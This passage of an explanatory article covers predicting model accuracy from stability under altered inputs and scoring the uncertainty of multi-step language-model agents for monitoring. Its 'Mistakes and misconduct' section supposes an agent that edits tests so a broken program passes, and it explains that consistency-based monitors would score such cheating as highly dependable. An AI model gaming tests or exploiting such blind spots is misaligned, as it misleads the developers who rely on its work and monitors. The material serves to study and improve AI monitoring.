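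| Basis of the prediction | $R^2$ | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Varied random alterations (RandAugment) | 0.892 | 3.97 |
| Model's confidence | 0.629 | 4.38 |
| Flips and crops | 0.361 | 6.03 |
| Erasing patches | 0.303 | 5.97 |

Whether the score works as a monitor depends on the choice of alterations. Flips and crops, the usual choice for test-time augmentation, did worse than plain confidence. For text, one altered copy per example was nearly as good as 100, but a larger set of examples gave better predictions.

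The method was less dependable on specialized text. Ng and colleagues tested it on clinical notes, using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. None of the models were trained on such notes. With RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, $R^2$ was still between 0.69 and 0.74 for the three careful ways of rewording, but replacing words at random gave 0.03. For simpler networks trained from scratch, none of the methods exceeded 0.22.

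Ng and colleagues' method for predicting accuracy from stability requires labels from the shifted dataset, because it fits a line to other models' stability and accuracy on that dataset. A clinic without labelled Sydney photographs could see that stability had fallen, but it would have to guess how many diagnoses were now wrong. Ng and colleagues also advise checking the estimate on labelled data when suitable alterations are hard to define.

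### Agents that act in many steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. Rewording a question five times and comparing the short answers takes little compute. Doing the same for a 50-step task takes 250 steps, and the runs soon diverge. Once one run has opened a different file, its tenth step is no longer comparable with the tenth step of another run.

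Some actions can't safely be repeated. An agent run five times to pay an invoice could pay it five times. A developer can do the repeated runs in an isolated test environment, if one exists that behaves like the real system. The developer can also reword the instructions at one step and compare the actions the agent proposes before carrying out any of them. This avoids the side effects but doesn't show what would happen after each action.

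In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether scores designed for single answers work for agents, on five language models and four sets of tasks involving conversation and tools. They compared the probabilities of the words in each action, the consistency of repeated runs, and the model's own assessment of its run. All three kinds of score were often useful, but unevenly. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend retesting any such score on whole runs before relying on it. Their repeated runs resample the agent's behaviour without rewording the task, so it is still unclear whether rewording would find more errors.

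*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that good calibration at each step reveals little about the whole run. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and is perfectly calibrated at each one, reporting 95% confidence and being right in 95% of runs. The share of runs without a mistake is 95% if all the mistakes fall in the same 5% of runs, about 36% if the mistakes are independent, and zero if every run contains exactly one mistake.

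A monitor therefore needs a score for the whole run. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), this score should predict how well the run turns out, and there are two simple ways to compute it from the confidence in each step. Multiplying the step confidences treats mistakes as independent and penalizes length, so 100 steps at 99% give 37%. Taking the lowest confidence gives 99% for the same run because it ignores how small risks accumulate. Which method is better depends on whether later steps can repair an earlier mistake.

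A score computed at the end may come too late. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* argues that the main problem is early, confident mistakes that an agent can't undo. It calls for an estimate of reliability after every step, based on everything that has happened so far. Developers could also set the threshold according to the action, so that an agent may read a file even when its uncertainty is too high to let it delete one.

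### Mistakes and misconduct

The failures discussed so far are mistakes, but a model can also break a rule competently. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent edits the tests so that the broken program passes. If it does this under every wording of the request, the spread is zero and the confidence is high, so this action would score as one of the agent's most dependable. The same signal might raise an alarm over an agent that can't decide between two legitimate repairs.

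Disagreement between runs could help catch an agent that cheats under some wordings and not others. But the score would show only that the runs differ. Working out which run broke the rules would take a different kind of check, such as comparing the agent's changes with a list of files it may edit.

How often a model cheats also affects how likely an alarm from a dedicated cheating detector is to be real. Suppose the detector catches 80% of cheating runs and raises a false alarm on 10% of honest ones. If the model cheats in 1% of its runs, only 7.5% of the alarms are real, as in the earlier example. If the model cheats in 60% of its runs, about 92% of the alarms are real.

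Detection rates measured on ordinary inputs also stop being a guide if someone deliberately chooses inputs to defeat the monitor.
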